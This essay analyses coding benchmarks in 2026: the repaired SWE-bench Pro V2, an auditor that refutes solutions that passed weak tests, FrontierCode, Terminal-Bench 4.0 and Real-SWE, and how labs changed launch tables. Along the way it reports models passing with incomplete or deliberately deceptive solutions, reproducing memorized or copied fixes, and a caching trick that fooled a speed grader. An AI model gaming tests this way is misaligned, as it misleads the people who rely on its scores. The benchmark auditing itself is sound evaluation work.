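Morph lists developer-reported scores on the old version for four of these models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 64.6% to 95.5%, Sonnet 5 from 63.2% to 93.2%, GPT-5.6 Terra from 63.4% to 92.4% and Haiku 5.5 from 64.8% to 87.2%. Haiku 5.5 was nominally first when the four were practically tied, and is now last by 5 points. Part of that gap may come from the harness, since Dan and colleagues ran Haiku 5.5 in mini-swe-agent and the other three in their developers' harnesses.

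GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 259 tasks on the old version and 29 on V2. Scale dropped only 89 tasks, so at least 141 must have changed from fail to pass. Repairs probably account for many of these. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, for instance, had lost 44 runs because the old grader could not apply its tests when a model had edited the same sample file. The new grader fails no runs for that reason. But the set-up also affects scores. *TestJack* measured 51.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the old tasks, at medium reasoning effort in mini-swe-agent, while Dan and colleagues used a much higher effort setting in Codex. To isolate the effect of the repairs, someone would have to run one model in the same set-up on both versions.

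The Hard set is meant to separate models that score almost the same on V2. Experts removed three of the 54 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, leaving 51. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, although the two scored about the same on the other 591 tasks.

However, engineers edited the descriptions of 39 of the 51 tasks after selecting them. Some tasks had presumably been hard because the description left something out, and may now be fairly easy. Opus 5 fails only one of them. The set is also so small that the margin of error for Gemini's 58.8% is about 14 points, and the paper acknowledges that the Hard set cannot rank the top four systems.

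### Can wrong solutions still pass?

V2 removed tasks whose tests were known to check too little, but it added a check to the tests of only one task it kept. *TestJack*, also from October, introduces an automatic auditor and applies it to solutions that had passed the old version of SWE-bench Pro. The results suggest that many more tasks have this fault.

The auditor lists the requirements in the description, looks for one that the model's solution may violate and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the model's solution fails it. A second agent then reads the description and decides whether it requires the behaviour being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed in 751 of 1,462 attempts, and the auditor refuted 219 of those passes, which lowered the model's resolve rate from 51.4% to 36.4%.

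With two attempts per task, 219 refuted passes must come from at least 110 tasks. Scale dropped only 89 tasks, so at least 20 of the affected tasks are still in V2 with the same tests. The number is probably much higher, since many of the dropped tasks had other faults. Dan and colleagues describe V2 as correctly graded, but they checked only that the gold patch passes each task and that an empty patch fails it, and an empty patch is easier to catch than a plausible but incomplete solution.

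*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports that nearly half of its 100 engineer-written tasks come with alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions, which the grader has to classify correctly before release. Scale could add similar checks to V2.

The 219 refutations are an approximate count of wrong solutions, because the number depends on how strictly the auditor reads a description. *TestJack* gives an example from DeepSWE's task on the ABS language. One solution could assign new values to a list in reverse order, as the description asked, but went wrong when the new values came from the list itself, a real bug that a reviewer could easily miss. Reversing `[1, 2, 3]` in place would give `[1, 2, 1]`, because the code overwrites the 3 before reading it.

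On DeepSWE as a whole, the auditor refuted 43.5% of passes, or about 20% of all attempts. Datacurve's judge had found wrong solutions passing in only 0.3% of attempts. The choice of tasks alone can't explain a gap this large, so the auditor and the judge must have applied very different standards. *TestJack* also tried a shortcut, reusing tests from one solution on others. The full audit refuted only about half of the solutions that the shortcut refuted.

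The method examines only solutions that passed, so it cannot find correct ones that the tests rejected. It also treats the gold patch as correct. In the Flipt task where the developers had reversed the logic of `isnotoneof`, the auditor would discard a correct test because the gold patch fails it. Scale's blind check can catch some of these errors, since an engineer who follows a correct description would fail the faulty test.

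### What a repair cannot fix

V2 addresses most of Datacurve's criticism and much of OpenAI's. It states requirements that were previously unstated, corrects contradictions and removes the fixes that some models had found in the containers. It does not meet OpenAI's request for new tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. The tasks still come from old commits, and the fixes are still public.

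Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet does not stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorized in training. Every model in their table came out after those fixes were published, and later models will have had more chances to be trained on them. Memorization could also hide remaining faults. They argue that every task must be solvable because at least one system solved it, but a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the name the test requires. Scale's private tasks offer better protection, but V2 covers only the public set.

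V2 also leaves the best models very little room to improve. Opus 5 fails four tasks and Fable 5.1 fails six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, the best score is 45.5% on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 and 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, which gives partial credit and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Dan and colleagues argue that V2 is still useful for comparing cheaper models, measuring cost and checking whether an update has broken a coding product. Those are reasonable uses, but OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro for measuring progress among the best models, which V2 can hardly do.

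### Has anyone adopted it?

No developer or public leaderboard appears to have adopted V2 by early December 2026. Even Scale Labs' leaderboard still ranked models on the old set of 731 tasks on 22 October, a month after the repaired tasks came out. Morph lists 66.1% for Reflection AI's own model, Beam 1.0. That is 18 points below the lowest score the V2 paper reports on its 642 tasks, so it probably comes from the old tasks, and Reflection AI may have measured it before the repair.

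The scores may discourage developers, who have little to advertise when several competitors score nearly as well. V2's quality is less likely to be the obstacle, since V2 comes closer than the original to the audit trail that Ganhotra proposed, with published fault counts, grading scripts and results for each task.

Some people may use V2 without realising it. According to Morph, anyone who downloads SWE-bench Pro from the hosting site Hugging Face now gets the 642 repaired tasks by default and has to request the old version. If a score table labels both versions "SWE-bench Pro", a model could appear to have improved by 30 points when only the test has changed.

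## How did labs report coding ability by the end of 2026?

In April 2026, launch posts for coding models usually gave SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. By late September, the most prominent tests were the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Cognition's FrontierCode, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. SWE-bench Pro was no longer at the top of the posts, but some developers still reported scores on it.

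### Who still reported SWE-bench Pro?

The table covers five launches from the day after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to the end of September.

| Date | Model | Developer | Main coding tests | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | DeepSWE 72.7%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 88.8% | 64.6% |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Frontier-Bench 43.3%, CursorBench 3.2 | 79.2% |
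| 10 Sep 2026 | SWE-2 | Cognition | FrontierCode 1.1 50.0%, DeepSWE 73.0%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 92.8%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 27.3% | not in the launch table |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 1.1 54.6%, CursorBench 4.0 | not a headline test |
| 28 Sep 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 4.0 70.6% | not a headline test |

In May, Anthropic used SWE-bench Pro to report agentic coding ability in its results for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*. The text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published two months later and 16 days after OpenAI's withdrawal, doesn't mention any version of SWE-bench. It leads with Frontier-Bench, on which Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. The website gmagazine still lists Opus 5 at 79.2%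 on SWE-bench Pro and 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, presumably from Anthropic's fuller results.

Anthropic gave no reason for the change. It may have agreed with the audits, but it also had no SWE-bench Pro record to announce, because Opus 5 scored slightly below Claude Fable 5's 80.0%. On Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 scored higher than every other model.

Anthropic kept running the test. Morph's list of developer-reported scores includes 64.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had not released as of 28 September. The list also includes a score for Reflection AI's Beam 1.0. Labs can keep reporting a test in their long technical documents after dropping it from launch posts, and they can also report a new test there first. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. If that section was in the original version, Anthropic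 reported SWE-bench Pro a few weeks before OpenAI did.

Cognition dropped SWE-bench Pro. It had used the benchmark to present an earlier model, SWE-1.6, but *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results on four coding tests, none of them a version of SWE-bench. When Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October, it complained that most coding benchmarks saturate quickly and test how well a model follows a careful specification. It did not single out SWE-bench Pro or cite the audits.

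### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades

Cognition illustrates this complaint with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the model has to build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks of connected points. That part checks whether two networks have the same structure, a problem called graph isomorphism.

The instruction lists what the replacement must handle, what it can leave out and how the grader works. The grader first compares the new code's answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of network, including empty ones and ones where a point connects to itself. If the answers match, it measures speed on random pairs of networks with 300 points each. The geometric mean of the *n* speedups, which is the *n*th root of their product, must be at least 5,000. With two pairs, speedups of 2,500 and 10,000 would be just enough, since √(2,500 × 10,000) = 5,000.

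The instruction names the package and the library it must imitate, so a model can't fail this task because of an unstated function name. The grader compares behaviour and speed, so the model can organise the code in any way. The task is hard because very few programmers could make the function 5,000 times as fast, whereas tasks in SWE-bench Pro were often hard because the model had to work out what the tests required.

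The drawback of Terminal-Bench 4.0 is that few requests at work look like its tasks. Cognition calls it a great test of "pure model intelligence" but wants to know what a model does with an informal request.

### How FrontierCode grades

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the FrontierCode tasks, using projects they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each task.

FrontierCode gives a solution that passes the essential, or blocking, criteria a weighted score rather than a simple pass, so its scores are not resolve rates. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on version 2.0, but maintainers wouldn't necessarily merge 45.5% of its solutions. For example, it could have passed the blocking criteria on about 57% of the tasks and averaged 80% on those.

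The criteria cover whether the code works, reuses what the project already has and follows the project's conventions. Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should find and fix both.

FrontierCode grades work that the request leaves out, which is close to the fault OpenAI found in sympy-18199. Cognition argues that a careful developer could infer the extra work from the request and the existing code. That distinction is reasonable, but someone has to decide what a careful developer could infer for each task, and METR's study showed that maintainers don't always agree.

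In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found subtle mistakes in the original changes. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in a project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. A test that treats the original change as correct would have missed the hole, as SWE-bench Pro missed the reversed operator in Flipt.

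### How far apart do the new tests put the models?

Cognition ran eight models on both versions of FrontierCode, each at its best effort setting. These are the only scores in this section for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, and they don't show which tests those companies chose for their own launches.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
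| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. Opus 5.5's lead over second-placed GPT-6 Astra grew only from 1.3 to 2.7 points, while Astra's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from 5.7 to 14.2.

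The main part of version 1.1 has 100 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could shift a score near 50% by up to 10 points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all the models attempt the same tasks, but Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 were practically tied on version 1.1. They remain close on version 2.0.

The reference solutions in the new version change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. As with DeepSWE, larger tasks give a slightly less reliable model more chances to fail.

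SWE-2's launch table shows the same thing with four different tests. This version leaves out the older SWE-1.7 and adds the gap between the best and worst scores.

| Test | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 4.5 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 74.1% | 6.7 |
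| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 44.2% | 48.0% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 27.3% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 37.6 |

The six models look about equally good on the first three tests, and SWE-2 comes first on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-2 scores less than half as much as Fable 5.1 and Astra. Cognition's text compares SWE-2 with Astra on FrontierCode and DeepSWE, where it is "within a few points" at a quarter of the cost. That is accurate, but a buyer with difficult tasks would draw a quite different conclusion from the table's last row.

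In May, DeepSWE was the test that separated models. Four months later, these six models' scores on it differed by less than the 8-point margin of error that comes from having only 113 tasks.

SWE-bench Pro would not have shown the differences either. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were practically tied on the old version, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sol scored 37.3% in Cognition's table and Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). The set-ups may differ, but hardly by enough to explain a 27-point gap.

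The same post reports 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5. Less than three weeks earlier, the best score in Cognition's table was 57.9%, so Terminal-Bench 4.0 may not separate the best models for long. Even when a benchmark's scores are widely spread, the order of the top models may not be meaningful. In November, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on chains of 5 to 15 requests, each building on the code the model wrote for the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its runs and the next best model in 17.8%. Each model ran 69 tasks four times, so the difference is two runs out of 276.

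The chains average about eight steps, so a model that passed each step 82% of the time would complete only about 20% of them.

### Which tests did Artificial Analysis use?

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists ten tests in the general Intelligence Index as of September. The two coding tests are Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, which covers scientific programming. In October, FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in the separate Coding Agent Index, and by then neither index included a SWE-bench test.

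Checking a developer's results has become expensive. Running the September index on Opus 5.5 at its highest effort cost $8,708, or about $6 per task. A newspaper or a university group could afford that now and then, but not for every model at every effort setting.

### Tests on private or newly written code

Real-SWE, from September, uses code that has never been public. In *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs says it licensed codebases from real businesses, including those for an events app with more than 200,000 users and a service that processes bank statements. In one task, a billing service has started issuing invoices without tax. The model must work out which of several tax rules applies to each business, get some of the rates from an outside tax service, leave exempt customers untaxed and file each settled sale. It works with test copies of the services used by the company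 that supplied the code.

Specific Labs ran eight models, each in a coding-agent harness, usually the developer's own. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol was last with 16.2%.

This ranking is weak evidence, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 80 runs per model. The margin of error for Fable 5.1's score would be about 11 points if those runs were independent, and about 30 points if a model always passed or always failed a given task. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and first and last place are 22.6 points apart. The low scores suggest that such work is difficult for every model, although a single badly graded task would lower the highest possible score by 10 points.

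Outsiders can't easily check whether Real-SWE has faults. Nearly everything known about the faults in SWE-bench Pro came from people who could read its public tasks. Kim's check of DeepSWE also relied on published solutions and graders. Nobody outside Specific Labs can check Real-SWE this way unless the company gives them access. Under Specific Labs' rule, the request must state any behaviour the grader checks, or the model must be able to discover it. Scale had a similar aim when it wrote the interface sections for SWE-bench Pro.

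Private test tasks are also not completely secret. Testing a commercial model usually requires sending them to the developer's servers, so their secrecy depends on the developer's promises about data as well as the benchmark owner's discretion.

ExpertCrowd-SWE is a compromise, with 24 of its 100 tasks public and the rest private. If outsiders checked all 24 and found nothing wrong, up to about 12% of the private tasks could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level, assuming the public tasks are a random sample. That is much better than no check, but it wouldn't rule out a problem nearly as large as the one in SWE-bench Verified. If the owner chose its best tasks to publish, the check would be weaker evidence about the private ones.

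By contrast, Snorkel AI published the dataset for its Senior SWE-Bench. Snorkel AI shows SWE-bench Pro's long Open Library description beside a realistic request that has 639 characters and no names from the code. A solution counts as a "tasteful solve" only if it passes both the fixed tests and the tests that an AI agent writes for it. It must also reach minimum ratings for quality and for following the project's practices, and keep unnecessary code within a limit.

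Under these rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 16.0%. In late July, Snorkel AI's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) placed Opus 5 second behind Fable 5, and first on tasks that involve finding bugs and performance problems. Anyone can inspect the benchmark's tasks, but later models can also train on them, so it will probably need new ones. The "2026.06" in the dataset's name suggests that Snorkel AI expects to replace it.

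Publishing the tasks also exposes the grader. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders before releasing their benchmark and describe which attacks worked. In a task to speed up the cryptography library BoringSSL, a program could store its answers and return them when the same input came up again. That made one function appear 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

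### What do the owners of the tests want?

Academic researchers created SWE-bench, and OpenAI paid for the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified. Most of the tests that replaced it belong to companies that have products or services to sell to the model developers they rank, or that rank their own models.

Scale AI and Datacurve sell training data to AI developers, and a test that exposes a weakness in the leading models also advertises data that would correct it. This gives both companies a useful incentive to make hard tests, but also an incentive to make tests that resemble the data they sell. The second is less useful because a developer that buys such data may improve more on the test than on other tasks.

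Cognition's position is more awkward because it sells the coding agent Devin, trains its own model and ranks that model against rivals' models on its own benchmark. It also appears to supply endorsements, since one customer comment in Anthropic's Opus 5 post praises the model's FrontierCode score and its work "within Devin".

Cognition trained SWE-2 for the same qualities it measures, coding ability and low cost. During training, the model earned a reward of *S* − *λC*, where *S* is 1 if it solved the task and 0 if not, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *λ* sets how much cost matters at each effort level. Cognition then evaluated the model by plotting its FrontierCode score against cost. Training for both is legitimate, but a company that does so will naturally choose charts that show the result, and other developers may have trained their models for something else.

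The results give little sign of favouritism. SWE-2 came third of eight on FrontierCode 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, which Cognition still published. SWE-2's lower score on the new version does not appear to come from tuning to the old tasks, because Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount. SWE-2 was 5.8 points ahead of Kimi K3 on the old version and 6.2 points ahead on the new one, so the gains from that training carried over to tasks that Cognition released after the model.

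CursorBench belongs to the company that makes Cursor, a code editor that offers other developers' models. Anthropic cited it in the launches of Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The company knows its users' requests well, but readers have to take its scores on trust.

### How did the launch tables change?

Anthropic's launches of Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 5.5 in September make a fair comparison because both models belong to the same line.

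| | Claude Opus 4.7, April | Claude Opus 5.5, September |
|---|---|---|
| Main coding tests | SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 1.1, CursorBench 4.0 |
| Owners | Scale AI; the SWE-bench team and OpenAI; the Terminal-Bench project | The Terminal-Bench project; Cognition; Cursor |
| Claim about progress | Gains over Opus 4.6, with suspect tasks removed as a check | The level of Fable 5.1 on most work, at 40% lower cost than Opus 5 |

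The September tests are the ones listed under agentic coding in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). The number of main tests stayed at three, but only Terminal-Bench is on both the earlier and September lists, and its two versions can't be compared. Two of the September tests belonged to companies that sell coding tools built on models like Claude.

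Cost became a prominent part of announcements. The second sentence of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives a 40% cost saving. The paragraph on performance in the post's opening has no benchmark percentages. It reports instead that the model cut a web app's load times in 39 of 40 attempts, and that a tester migrated 680,000 lines of code in less than a day.

That figure depends on the effort setting. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic lowered the price per token by 20%, and most of the remaining saving came from changing the default effort from high to medium. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, against 73,000 for Opus 5. That is 63% more tokens at a 20% lower price, so the tokens for each task cost about 30% more. The model's best scores and its lowest costs come from different settings.

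At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched Opus 5's best score for a little over a fifth of the cost. A table with one score per model would not show this. OpenAI's opening table for GPT-5.5 in April gave one score per model on each test, while Anthropic's charts for Opus 5 in July plotted scores at several effort settings against cost per task.

Independent rankings now do something similar. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists the harness, cost and time for each result on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard. In June, GPT-5.5 was 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but it cost twice as much per task and took almost five times as long. It scored 73.2%, well below the 82.7% OpenAI had reported, so the set-up still mattered as much as it had on SWE-bench Pro.

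Notes on method changed too. The footnote for Opus 4.7 dealt with memorised solutions. The one for Opus 5 lists the harness, the computing platform and the number of attempts per task (five). It also states that Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of the model's requests during the Frontier-Bench run, and that the older Opus 4.8 took over when they did. Such blocking hardly affected scores a year earlier.

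gmagazine reports that the filters were triggered in 26% of Fable 5's attempts and 4% of Opus 5's. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, Opus 5 scored 43.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. If Opus 4.8 did all the work in the affected attempts and succeeded at its usual rate, Fable 5 solved about 39% of the others and Opus 5 about 44%, which would shrink the gap between them from almost 10 points to about 5. This correction is rough because the affected tasks may not have been typical. Fable 5's reported 33.7% is the relevant score for customers, who get the filters too, but it is too low as a measure of what the model can do.

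Frontier-Bench and "Terminal-Bench 3.0" may be the same test. gmagazine describes Frontier-Bench as a 74-task successor to Terminal-Bench 2.1, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5 a nearly identical score of 43.5% on "Terminal-Bench 3.0".

### What would have changed anyway?

Rising scores alone would have led labs to drop SWE-bench Verified from launch posts in 2026. Vals AI stopped running it on new models because scores had saturated, and did not mention faulty tests or contamination. On 1 September, the top three models in its results scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so four tasks separated first from third. Opus 5, which scored 97.0%, must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found flawed in February, so even those tasks were barely lowering scores by then.

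SWE-bench Pro would probably have become too easy as well. Two models from July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, each solved more than 95% of the tasks in the repaired version. Even allowing for differences in tasks and settings, the faulty tests seem to have made it look as if models had more room to improve on the benchmark than they did. With fair tests from the start, developers might have needed a harder benchmark even sooner.

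Terminal-Bench points to the same conclusion. It went from version 2.0 in the April launches to 4.0 in September without any comparable scandal.

Labs' attention to cost and effort also predates the dispute. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. By September 2026, labs had switched from reporting tokens to reporting dollars. Franzen attributes this to competition over how much useful work a customer gets per dollar, which seems right, since prices for similar models differed severalfold.

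The audits' influence is easier to see in how people build and choose tests. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June after some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, a problem that harder tasks with the same leak would not have solved. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 counts of vague descriptions and unfair tests as the reason for one of their main design choices. Wherever possible, they take the request and the grader from the same outside source, such as a programming language's official specification, and the grader uses only the interface that the request describes. Two rounds of engineers then check that every graded behaviour is stated or follows from the source.

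On 8 July, OpenAI called for tasks written by experienced developers, but the move to such tasks is harder to credit to OpenAI because it had already begun. Datacurve had released DeepSWE in May. FrontierCode 1.1 was already in use by 24 July, when Anthropic launched Opus 5, and each of its tasks took more than 40 hours to create, so work on it must have begun well before OpenAI's post.
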